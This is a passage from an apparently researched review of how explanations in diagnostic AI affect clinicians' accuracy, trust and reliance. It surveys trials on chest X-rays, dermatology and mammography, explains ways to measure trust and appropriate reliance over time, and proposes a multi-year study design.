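Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's condition. They assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased model. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image explanations of the predictions.

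The explanations revealed the models' bias. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes a model that tended to predict heart failure in overweight people and whose explanation highlighted body fat. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes other explanations that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the explanations obvious and had expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

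| What the clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The researchers estimated that explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss, with a plausible range from −2.7 to +7.2. Explanations could therefore have undone more than half of it, but they clearly did not undo all of it.

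In the earlier example, the radiologist rechecked the film because the heat map highlighted a pacemaker lead. Many of these clinicians apparently did not treat odd highlights as a reason to recheck. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% of them did not know that a model could be systematically biased, and someone who doesn't expect bias may not recognize it when the model highlights a patch of fat. They were also hospital generalists, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who read fewer chest films than radiologists do. A radiologist who has dismissed hundreds of marks on nipple shadows might well have done better.

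### Gains that come from accepting right answers

In an online experiment in 2022, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the advice. Others saw a typical image of the suggested diagnosis to compare with the patient's X-ray.

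When the AI's advice was right, physicians who saw boxes diagnosed 92.8% of films correctly, compared with 85.3% for those who saw typical images. When the advice was wrong, physicians diagnosed 23.6% correctly with boxes and 26.1% with typical images, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Boxes also made physicians agree with the AI faster, whether or not it was right. Boxes did not significantly change how useful physicians thought the advice was or how confident they felt, so the physicians seem not to have noticed the boxes' influence.

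If the same rates held for software that is right 95% of the time, physicians would diagnose 89% of films correctly with boxes and 82% with typical images. The whole advantage of the boxes would come from films that the software had read correctly, so the higher overall accuracy wouldn't show that boxes help physicians catch errors. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation is better than none.

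In studies that compared AI advice with and without an explanation, the explanation sometimes added little. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the regions that influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

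Some favourable trials included no wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, and it recommended further research on how explanations affect people's responses to errors.

The benefit of explanations that trials show most clearly is that they persuade clinicians to accept correct advice. A good track record does this too, so years of good results could plausibly replace that benefit. A radiologist who already accepts nearly all of her software's correct outputs has little to gain from a heat map that makes them more convincing. The trials provide much less evidence that explanations help clinicians catch errors. Radiologists may therefore lose little when they stop opening today's heat maps, but only because the heat maps were never a good defence against errors.

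### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested whether an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students trained to read chest X-rays, but most were not radiologists. Each judged 80 films with advice that was right 70% of the time. The advice came alone for 20 films, with a heat map for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20.

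Across all the films, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants with written explanations were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both.

Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, separately from rating the advice itself. An explanation can be mostly accurate and still support a wrong diagnosis. For example, it might correctly describe a hazy area low in the lung but attribute it to pneumonia when the cause is fluid. When wrong advice came with a relatively accurate written explanation, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with it than when they saw no explanation. Poor explanations of wrong advice, particularly heat maps, tended to help because they exposed the error.

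Explanations helped when their quality matched that of the advice. In those cases, combining text with a heat map raised accuracy by 7.1 points over text alone and 4.5 points over a heat map alone. But a hospital can't show only such explanations, because it would first have to know which advice was wrong.

The participants liked written explanations best and ranked heat maps below no explanation. They also thought the AI was 17% less accurate with heat maps than with text, although it was equally accurate with both. Written explanations made errors hardest to catch, so the participants' preferences in this study were a poor guide to what would help them, even though they had just used every format.

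Fluent text had a similar effect on the public in a larger study. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025, later in *Nature Medicine*), Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images, with help on either the first or second attempt from an AI that was right about ten of them. They saw the AI's prediction and confidence, either alone or with a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

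| What came with the prediction | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The explanation formats that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. In one example, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the language model's explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. This was true, but a person without training would not know that harmless moles can be irregular too.

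Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. The physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, whichever explanation they saw, and the researchers concluded that medical expertise protected them. But without AI, the physicians named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so bad advice could hardly lower their accuracy. A stronger sign of resilience is that 320 medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did on the same task.

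HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reported that clinicians did best when they saw the prediction without an explanation. In the study's preprint, the prediction alone raised physicians' accuracy by 25.8 points and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7, but the difference could be due to chance. With written explanations, however, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it had without AI, which could help them decide when to ask a colleague.

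Explanations can also raise clinicians' confidence without significantly improving their diagnoses. In a melanoma trial described in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), 116 dermatologists diagnosed the same lesions alone, then with an AI's verdict, and finally with explanations as well. Their confidence and trust were higher with explanations than with the verdict alone, according to *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, but Xu and colleagues report that the explanations did not significantly improve diagnoses. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), did find an improvement.

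### What a clinician can verify, and how long it takes

These results are mixed partly because a clinician can check some AI findings by looking but not others, as already seen with marked nodules and malignancy scores. An outline around a lump helps her confirm that the lump exists, but not that it is malignant.

This may help to explain a surprising result in Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*. Their participants were 17 radiologists, five oncologists and six other clinicians involved in breast cancer diagnosis. They classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, first alone and then in four rounds with an AI that was about 81% accurate. Each round had ten images and added more information:

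1. the AI's classification
2. the probability of each of the three classes
3. the location of the suspected tumour
4. the location, with areas of high and low confidence marked

The AI improved accuracy in every round, but accuracy was 7.3 points lower in the third round and 6.8 points lower in the fourth than in the first. Trust did not change significantly between rounds. In the fourth round, the clinicians took longer and found the AI harder to understand. Since everyone did the rounds in the same order, tiredness or harder images could also have caused the decline. The experiment is weak evidence that showing locations does harm, but it does not support the idea that more explanation is always better.

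Checking explanations also takes time. Participants in the chest X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues spent an average of 36.0 seconds on a film without an explanation, 39.6 with a heat map and 43.1 with a heat map and text. Seven extra seconds on each of 31 films would add less than four minutes to a radiologist's day. Seven seconds would be a large addition for breast screening readers, who in the Swedish study spent about 13 seconds on two readings of a mammogram with AI. Wrong explanations often look reasonable, and a reader under that pressure may glance at one too briefly to notice the error.

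Explanations can help people even when the AI is wrong. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of how the public understands radiology reports, some people who were wrong at first moved towards the right answer after seeing an explanation for the AI's prediction, which was also wrong. The explanation may have drawn their attention to evidence that they interpreted better than the AI had.

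### Alternatives for someone who knows the software

Clinicians who have used the software for a long time already know roughly how good it is. They mostly need help deciding which outputs to check, and explaining every output is an inefficient way to give them that help.

Diagnostic software could flag its own unreliable predictions. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports on a mammography study that Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Harvard, and her colleagues presented at a 2026 conference. Their system sorts cases into three zones: those where radiologists can rely on the AI's positive prediction, those where they can rely on its negative prediction, and those where the AI is uncertain and radiologists should use their own judgment.

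Radiologists detected 61.7% of cancers alone, 73.3% with standard AI and 95% with the three zones (the article's summary gives 93%). Their negative readings were right 66.4% of the time alone, 71.1% with standard AI and 94.6% with the zones. In ordinary screening, that figure is above 99% because few women have cancer, so cancer must have been far more common in this test. Specificity did not differ significantly, but a small study could miss a rise in false alarms, and Bahl said larger studies are needed. The result is promising, but it doesn't show how radiologists would use the zones in a clinic.

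There is other evidence that an AI can identify its less reliable predictions. RSNA describes a Dutch study in which the AI was certain about 38% of mammograms. Its ability to separate cancers from healthy cases scored 0.96 when it was certain and 0.87 when it wasn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* points out that the researchers could not observe how radiologists would change their behaviour, because they simulated the workflow with past mammograms.

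Suppose an AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and flags 200 cases as uncertain, including 35 of the 50 errors. A clinician who checks only those 200, and notices 80% of the errors she checks, catches 28. In the earlier example, a clinician who checked 300 cases without flags caught only 12. With flags, she also doesn't have to learn the software's weak spots. However, she would miss the 15 unflagged errors, and an update or a change in patients could make the flags less reliable.

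Confidence scores can also influence clinicians in unhelpful ways. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a second analysis of their experiment, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) found that clinicians sensibly trusted the AI less and took longer when its confidence was below 90%. When confidence was higher, accuracy was 1.5 points lower than on images without a score. The researchers attribute this to overreliance, but all the images without scores came from the first round with the AI, so the order of the rounds could be responsible here too.

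The software could show how accurate it has been on the kind of finding it has just reported. One mammography AI was right far more often about masses than about microcalcifications, so a reader who saw those figures would know to be more doubtful of its microcalcification marks. Many of the pathologists who trained with Cai and colleagues' prostate cancer system valued this kind of advice. But the figures can't identify which individual marks are wrong, and the hospital would have to update them with every new version of the software.

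**Explanations on request or on disagreement.** Xu and colleagues suggest that software give a short rationale in routine cases and fuller evidence, such as similar cases or conflicting features, when the clinician's first diagnosis differs from its own. In the earlier example, a radiologist and her software disagreed on 14% of films, or about four a day. Those films would include nine-tenths of the software's errors.

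Showing explanations when the clinician and the AI disagree works only if she settles on her own diagnosis first. If she simply adopts the AI's answer, there is no disagreement and no explanation appears. Xu and colleagues found that showing the AI's suggestion first tended to increase the share of people who were right only when the AI was right. Among physicians given written explanations, that share rose by 19 percentage points. The figure may overstate deference, because it would also count physicians who didn't recognise the diseases that the AI got wrong. Errors that the clinician and the AI both make would also go unexplained, because there would be no disagreement.

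Explanations shown only on request depend even more on the clinician, who has to suspect a problem before opening one. In the study of AICare, a tool that let clinicians open the trend behind each risk factor, senior clinicians explored the data more actively than junior ones and used it to challenge the AI. This suggests that experienced clinicians don't necessarily lose interest in evidence they can question.

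The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed "evaluative AI", which would not recommend a diagnosis. The clinician would name the diagnoses she is considering, and the software would show her the evidence for and against each. She could not simply accept its answer, and she would see the evidence against the diagnosis she favours. But she would lose the software's recommendation, which a familiar user has good reason to want if the software is right more often than she is. Weighing several diagnoses for every film would also take time.

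The closest test so far showed explanations alongside the AI's recommendation. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of output from the language model GPT-4. One group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another saw five possible diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, with reasons for and against each. A third saw step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

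Step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no AI and by 7.2 points compared with the plain diagnosis. The list of five raised it by only 2.5 points compared with no AI, which could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. But the model itself was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis and 65% for its first choice in the list of five. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning therefore received more accurate advice as well as a better explanation. The list was also a weak version of Miller's idea, because the model chose and ranked the diagnoses itself.

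### Trials of newcomers

Almost all of these trials lasted a single session, with clinicians who were new to the system. One of the Thai chest radiologists would take less than three days to read the 80 films in the study by Kayser and colleagues, and most participants in other trials saw 20 cases or fewer. Kayser and colleagues told participants that they were using a different AI in each condition, so that experience with one would not affect the next. This is good practice for comparing formats, but it removes the familiarity that would matter to a long-term user. About 65% of the clinicians in Rezaeian and colleagues' experiment had used AI for breast cancer diagnosis before, but none had used this system. The researchers warn that long-term use might have significantly different effects.

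The AIs in the trials were also wrong much more often than a mostly correct diagnostic AI. Their error rates ranged from about one case in six for the members of the public in Xu and colleagues' study to half of the predictions that Jabbour and colleagues showed. A clinician in her third year of using a mostly correct AI might see an error once or twice a day, or hardly ever. She might have learned that a heat map over the ribs usually means a mistake, and so catch errors that the newcomers in these trials missed. Or she might no longer look at heat maps closely enough to notice which areas they highlight. The trials can't show which is more likely, because their participants had not yet had time to learn to read the explanations or to ignore them.

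## How to measure change in trust and explanation needs over time

To find out whether long-term users learn to read explanations or to ignore them, researchers would have to follow the same clinicians for years and measure trust, reliance and explanation needs separately, because each can change while the others stay the same. Few researchers have tried this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, 20 of which used novices, and lists changes in reliance over time as a gap in the research.

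### Questionnaires about trust

The most widely used trust questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force. A journal version followed in 2000. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive".

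Some researchers reverse the five distrust ratings and average all 12 into one score, while others score trust and distrust separately. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues tested both approaches in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2025) with 1,485 people who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. A single score fitted the answers poorly, while two scores fitted them acceptably.

Combining trust and distrust ratings into one score can hide changes in long-term users. Suppose a radiologist's ratings in her first month average 5 on the trust statements and 2.6 on the distrust statements. Three years later, her trust ratings average 6 because the software has so often been right, and her distrust ratings average 4 because she has learned which findings it gets wrong. Her combined score is 5.2 both times, so a researcher using only that score would report no change.

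The scale may also encourage favourable answers. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found that ratings on it tend to be positive (*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*). A constant bias does little harm when researchers compare the same person's ratings over time, but a clinician who starts near the maximum of 7 has little room to show that her trust has grown.

Twelve statements are too many to give a busy clinician every week. Many researchers instead ask a single question, such as "How much do you trust this system?", but the wording varies between studies, and a single answer can't be checked for consistency. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) presents a three-statement version that gave results similar to the full scale. Its tests used written scenarios and people's stated intentions, so they do not show how well the short version predicts what clinicians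 do.

People also struggle to separate trust from related judgements. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 members of the British public judged an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions. They could barely distinguish their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness or its likely accuracy. The researchers measured calibration as the gap between people's ratings and the AI's actual performance on the cases they saw. Calibration did not improve steadily over the 15 cases.

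It might work better to ask clinicians a more direct question, such as "Of the next 100 pneumothorax flags, how many do you expect to be right?" Researchers could compare the answers with audited accuracy for each type of finding. This would measure only beliefs about accuracy, but that is the part of trust clinicians should learn from the AI's track record.

Questionnaires can't replace observing how people use an AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they relied on an AI accounted for 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice and 7% in how often they used its explanations.

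### When the same rating comes to mean something else

A rating of 5 in the first month and a rating of 5 in the third year may not express the same attitude. Health researchers call this problem response shift, and they know it from patients who rate their quality of life before and after a long illness. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* describes three ways in which it happens, and all of them could affect clinicians who use AI:

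- **Recalibration:** a person's standard changes. A radiologist may at first compare the software with a poor older system, and later with a better one she has seen at a conference.
- **Reprioritisation:** the importance of different aspects changes. She may judge the software mainly by its false alarms at first and by its misses later.
- **Reconceptualisation:** the idea itself changes. Trust may at first mean that she expects correct answers, and later also that she expects the developer to warn her about updates.

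*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the term to a 1979 study of a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course, although in interviews they said it had helped. The researchers suspected that participants had become stricter judges of themselves, and proposed asking people after such a course to re-rate how they were before it. If the radiologist now says her first-month trust deserved a 3, her trust has risen by two points by her current standard. But after three years she may not remember her first month, and may describe it in whatever way makes a sensible story.

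Another check is to have clinicians rate the same written description of an imaginary system every year. If their ratings fall, their standards have probably risen. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* describes a statistical check that predicts each person's scores and looks for groups whose actual scores drift away from the predictions. This check needs at least three rounds of measurement. Interviews can show why a standard changed. *Response shifting* reviews 14 studies that used interviews or similar methods, and the researchers in all 14 inferred that response shift had occurred.

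A single overall trust rating is especially vulnerable to reprioritisation, where respondents change how much weight they give to different aspects of trust. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a three-wave survey of non-clinicians in which people came to see AI as more reliable while other trust ratings fell. An overall score could have risen or fallen, depending on which aspect respondents had in mind.

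### Measures of reliance

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the clinician's decision matches the AI's output. Hospitals can often calculate it from their records, but it includes cases in which the clinician would have reached the same answer alone. The switching rate is the share of cases in which the clinician changes her first answer after seeing the AI's. It excludes those cases, but it counts a switch to a wrong answer the same as a switch to a right one. Each measure appears in eight of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and they argue that neither can show whether people relied on the AI appropriately.

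For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate)

The formula is undefined when the clinician's first estimate equals the AI's, because the denominator is then zero. Nicolson and colleagues left out cases in which the two were within a week of each other. The formula also doesn't measure whether the clinician was right to rely on the AI, so they added a measure of appropriate reliance. Reliance was appropriate if the clinician moved towards the AI's estimate when it was closer to the truth than her first estimate, or did not move towards it when it was further away. This was the case for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

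On average, the clinicians' final estimates fell within the model's range for 70% of images without explanations and 73% with them, but some clinicians changed much more. One went from 49% to 98%, and another, who lost interest in the model's predictions and stopped revealing them, fell from 97% to 69%. A study of change over time should therefore measure each clinician's change before averaging across clinicians.

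For yes-or-no diagnoses, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures that score reliance on right and wrong advice separately. Both require the clinician to record an answer before seeing the AI's.

relative AI reliance = cases where she was wrong, the AI was right and she switched to the right answer / all cases where she was wrong and the AI was right

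relative self-reliance = cases where she was right, the AI was wrong and she kept the right answer / all cases where she was right and the AI was wrong

The radiologist in the earlier example is right 90% of the time alone, her software is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 films, only the software is right on 95 and only she is right on 45. If she switches to the software's answer on 76 of the 95, her relative AI reliance is 0.80. If she keeps her own answer on 27 of the 45, her relative self-reliance is 0.60. Always following the software would give her an AI reliance of 1 and a self-reliance of 0, and always ignoring it would reverse those scores.

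Reporting both numbers can reveal differences that a single score would hide. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to adopt right advice than explanations that listed influential features, but people who saw examples were less likely to resist wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 points in two comparisons, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

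Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance hardly changed (72% and 69%). Trust ratings were almost identical with and without highlighting, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the effect.

The two measures have drawbacks in a hospital. Both need the clinician's own first answer, but many systems show their marks as soon as the image opens. Asking for a first answer gives her a reason to think before she sees the marks, which may change the reliance that researchers want to observe. The measures also leave out cases in which she and the software make the same mistake, and they require a known correct diagnosis for every case.

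### Eight readers over three months

The study of chest X-ray software by Luis and colleagues shows what a researcher can learn from agreement alone. Four readers at each of two British sites reviewed 18 old films in each of ten sessions over three months. For each film, they accepted or rejected the software's output, and they could accept it only if they agreed with every finding. Each reader reviewed 180 films in total, about as many as one of the Thai chest radiologists reads in six days.

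The researchers analysed the decisions with a mixed-effects logistic model. The logistic part keeps predicted acceptance rates from rising above 100%. It works with odds, the number of acceptances for each rejection, and assumes that their logarithm changes by the same amount in every session. The mixed-effects part lets each reader start at a different level, so that 180 decisions by one reader who accepts unusually often don't count as evidence about readers in general.

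At the first site, agreement stayed flat at about 70% (the coefficient was −0.010 per session, P = .72). At the second, the model's estimate was:

log odds of accepting = 0.832 + 0.074 × session number

A coefficient of 0.074 means that the odds of agreement rose by about 8% per session. If agreement started at 70%, it would reach 83% by the tenth session, or about two more acceptances in 18 films. A coefficient this large would be unusual if nothing had changed (P = .020), but its plausible range, 0.012 to 0.137, would put agreement at 72% to 90% by the tenth session.

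Luis and colleagues also drew a cumulative sum chart for each reader. The line starts at zero and, with an expected agreement of 70%, rises by 0.3 for every output the reader accepts and falls by 0.7 for every rejection. It stays near zero if the reader keeps accepting 70% of outputs, and rises by 2.4 in a session where the reader accepts 15 of 18. Control limits mark how far the line might move by chance, and no reader's line crossed them. At the second site, one reader's line rose almost to the upper limit, another's drifted down, and the other two showed no sustained trend.

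The model and the charts can both be right, because the model pools the readers and can detect a drift too small to see in any one of them. But it assumes that all the readers at a site change at the same rate, and one of these four changed in the opposite direction. With so few readers, one person could account for much of the average rise. Differences between the sites might also matter, since the readers at the first were experienced radiographers working in dedicated sessions, while those at the second were registrars who read the films around clinical duties and on-call work.

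The abstract describes the rise as a sign of "evolving automation bias", but agreement alone can't rule out well-founded trust. For example, suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs are right and two readers each accept about 83% of the 1,000.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 900) | 801 (89%) | 760 (84.4%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 100) | 30 (30%) | 70 (70%) |
| Agreement rate | 83% | 83% |

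Reader B accepts more than twice as many incorrect outputs as the other reader and also rejects more correct ones, yet no analysis of agreement could distinguish the two readers.

### Later outcomes and planted errors

A researcher has to know which outputs were wrong to tell Reader A from Reader B. Biopsies, later scans and expert panels can provide that information, but it arrives slowly and is more complete for some patients than others. It is scarcest for the most dangerous errors. In the earlier example of a disease that affects 1% of patients, the software missed one of the radiologist's cases every 32 working days, so collecting 40 misses would take more than five years.

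A quicker method is to plant wrong outputs, under safeguards, and record whether the clinician notices them. Forty planted errors per reader would be enough to distinguish the two readers above. If one accepted 12 and the other accepted 28, the plausible ranges for their true acceptance rates would be about 17% to 47% and 54% to 83%. With only ten planted errors each, the ranges would overlap widely.

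Airport security offers a precedent. X-ray machines at many airports insert images of guns, knives or explosives into scans of passengers' bags. The software tells the screener soon afterwards that the threat was artificial, and supervisors use the results for training. This keeps screeners expecting threats that they would otherwise rarely see.

Baggage screening is only partly comparable to medicine. A screener can rescan a bag in seconds, but a false finding in a patient's record could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, and a removed warning could delay treatment. Researchers should therefore never alter the software's output for a current patient. They can instead add old films with known diagnoses to the ordinary reading list, choosing ones the software gets wrong, and keep the resulting reports out of all records. Using real mistakes also means researchers do not have to invent a heat map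 to match a made-up error.

Using old films as tests takes time that current patients need, and clinicians deserve to know that they are being tested. A hospital could tell them in advance that some films will be tests without saying which, reveal each test after the clinician has reported on it, and keep individual results away from their managers. The warning will probably make clinicians more careful, so the measured error rates may be too low. Frequent planted errors would also make the software seem less accurate than it is, which could undo the track record whose effect the researchers want to study.

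### Measures of explanation need

Researchers can measure expressed demand in several ways, and each can mislead them.

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to managers or developers | Information clinicians want enough to ask for | Wants they have stopped mentioning |
| Openings of a heat map or other panel | Each choice to look | Why they did not look; panels that appear automatically |
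| Viewing time | How long a panel stays open | Whether the clinician is studying it, confused by it or on the phone |
| Eye tracking | Where the clinician looks | Whether she is looking at the heat map or the anatomy under it |
| Brief surveys during work | What she wanted for the film she has just read | The busiest moments, when she ignores the survey |
| Forced choices | Which kind of information she prefers | Kinds that nobody listed; whether she wants any of them |

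How often clinicians open an explanation is the easiest measure to collect for years, because the software can log it. But a radiologist may leave a heat map closed because she doesn't want it, has no time, or formed the habit when the software was worse. She may also have found it useless, like the clinician in the ultrasound study who said the explanations made them lose interest in the model. A one-tap question after a few randomly chosen films each week could separate these reasons: "You didn't open the heat map. Not needed, no time, not helpful, or didn't think of it?" People may learn to tap an answer without thinking, as de Jong warns about repeated prompts, so researchers should ask rarely.

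Researchers also have to count explanation views separately for cases where the clinician agrees with the software and cases where the clinician disagrees. Suppose a radiologist reads 31 films a day, disagrees with the software on 14% of them, and opens the heat map for 80% of disagreements and 2% of agreements. She opens about four heat maps a day. If an update halves the disagreements, she opens about 2.3 a day, even though her habits haven't changed.

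Studies should also count explanation use and evidence checks separately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who made more use of the AI's explanations reported relying on it more, while those who checked the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. A clinician might check evidence by zooming in on the film or opening last year's scan. The link between explanation use and reliance, though weak, is the opposite of what we would expect if trust replaced the need for explanations. It suggests that some people treat an explanation as part of the advice.

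Studies that measure viewing time need large samples. Clinicians in the ultrasound study spent an average of 17.2 seconds on an image without explanations and 19.6 seconds with them, but times varied so much that the difference could be due to chance.

Researchers could track changes in the kind of information clinicians want by asking them once a year to choose between two options for a realistic case. One pair might be a heat map and the software's accuracy on this finding, and another might be three similar past cases and a note on the last update. Adding the option "neither, and finish five seconds sooner" would show whether clinicians think the information is worth the extra time.

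None of these measures captures functional need. One clinician in the ultrasound study, whose estimates matched the model's range on every image, wrote that proven accuracy was "as much explanation as I need". The comment clearly expresses low demand for explanations, but it can't show whether one would have exposed a wrong prediction.

### Designs that follow clinicians for years

Repeated interviews are cheap and can reveal needs that nobody thought to measure. The Glasgow interviews, held before and after lung cancer software was introduced, showed that staff had misjudged how they would react to false alarms. But interviews rely on people remembering accurately and answering candidly.

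In an interrupted time series, researchers record a measure every month before and after an event and check whether the measure jumps or its trend changes slope. This would suit a hospital that plans to update its software or switch off its heat maps. The design is weak when something else happens at about the same time, as when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme soon after the centres in the deskilling study began using AI. There is also no baseline for how often clinicians open explanations before the software is introduced.

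A staggered rollout makes it easier to separate the effects of familiarity from those of software updates. Researchers randomly assign hospitals different dates to start using the same software. In a given month, some clinicians may have used it for two years and others for two weeks, but all have the same version. If the two groups differ, familiarity is a likely cause, because both received the update. Without random assignment, keen hospitals would start first, and their staff might already differ from the rest.

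Changes in the cases can be mistaken for changes in the clinicians. Clinicians may agree with the AI more often because winter brings more obvious pneumonias, or because a new scanner produces clearer images. Having them read the same set of old films at intervals removes this problem if they don't remember the films.

Average trust can also appear to rise because sceptics stop using the software. Suppose 12 of 20 clinicians rate their trust at 6 and eight rate it at 3, for an average of 4.8. Two years later, six of the sceptics have stopped using the software, and the average among the remaining users is 5.6, although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can avoid this error by tracking each clinician's ratings over time and continuing to survey those who leave. Clinicians who choose to open explanations may also differ in other ways from those who don't. De Jong cites research on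 chess players in which the way people chose to use AI feedback determined whether they improved.

Random assignment deals with this. Chen and colleagues compared four versions of their planning tool for gig drivers while the drivers used it in real work, and measured trust repeatedly. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent study with experienced users of diagnostic AI, removing explanations in randomly chosen weeks and restoring them in others. Of these designs, only this one tests functional need directly. Removing explanations briefly is probably easy to defend ethically, because trials have found little evidence that today's explanations help clinicians catch errors.

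### A study that would answer the question

Suppose 20 hospitals are about to install the same chest X-ray software, and 200 of their clinicians who have never used diagnostic AI agree to take part in a study. Researchers randomly assign the hospitals start dates spread over 18 months and follow every clinician for three years, including those who stop using the software.

The researchers hold four-week test periods in the first month, after one year and after three years. In two of the four weeks, chosen at random, the software hides its explanations. A clinician who wants one for a particular patient can restore it by pressing a button and giving a one-line reason, so each request takes some effort. In each test period, the reading list also includes 40 old films with known diagnoses, two a day. The software is wrong on 12 of them, six in the weeks with explanations and six in the weeks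 without. The software's errors on current patients continue as usual, and the researchers check these against later outcomes where they can.

The main outcome is how many more planted errors clinicians catch with explanations than without. Each test period would include 1,200 planted errors with explanations and 1,200 without, enough to estimate that benefit to within about four percentage points. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about eight points in the benefit between the first month and the third year. The change would need to be somewhat larger if errors by the same clinician are correlated. In the trial with biased models, explanations recovered only about two points of accuracy, and detecting a change that small would take far more clinicians.

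Alongside this, the researchers log openings for agreements and disagreements, repeat the forced choices, and score trust and distrust separately. They also have the clinicians read some old films without any AI, to find out whether their own skill has changed. The results could then distinguish the possible answers:

| Between the first month and the third year | Answer |
|---|---|
| Openings fall, and explanations no longer help clinicians catch errors | The need fades |
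| Openings and the benefit stay about the same | The need persists |
| Clinicians open fewer heat maps but increasingly choose accuracy figures or update notes | Demand changes in kind |
| Openings fall, but clinicians still catch fewer errors without explanations | Demand fades and the need remains |

If a kind of explanation made no difference even in the first month, clinicians would have had no functional need for it that could fade, and the study could measure only how their demand for it changed.

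A hospital that has already used its software for four years can no longer test its clinicians in their first month of use. But it could run the same four-week test now, comparing its long-term users with new colleagues of similar seniority from hospitals without AI. This comparison would be weaker than following the same clinicians over time, because people who choose to move may differ from those who stay. But it would take months instead of years and would show whether explanations still help the long-term users catch errors.
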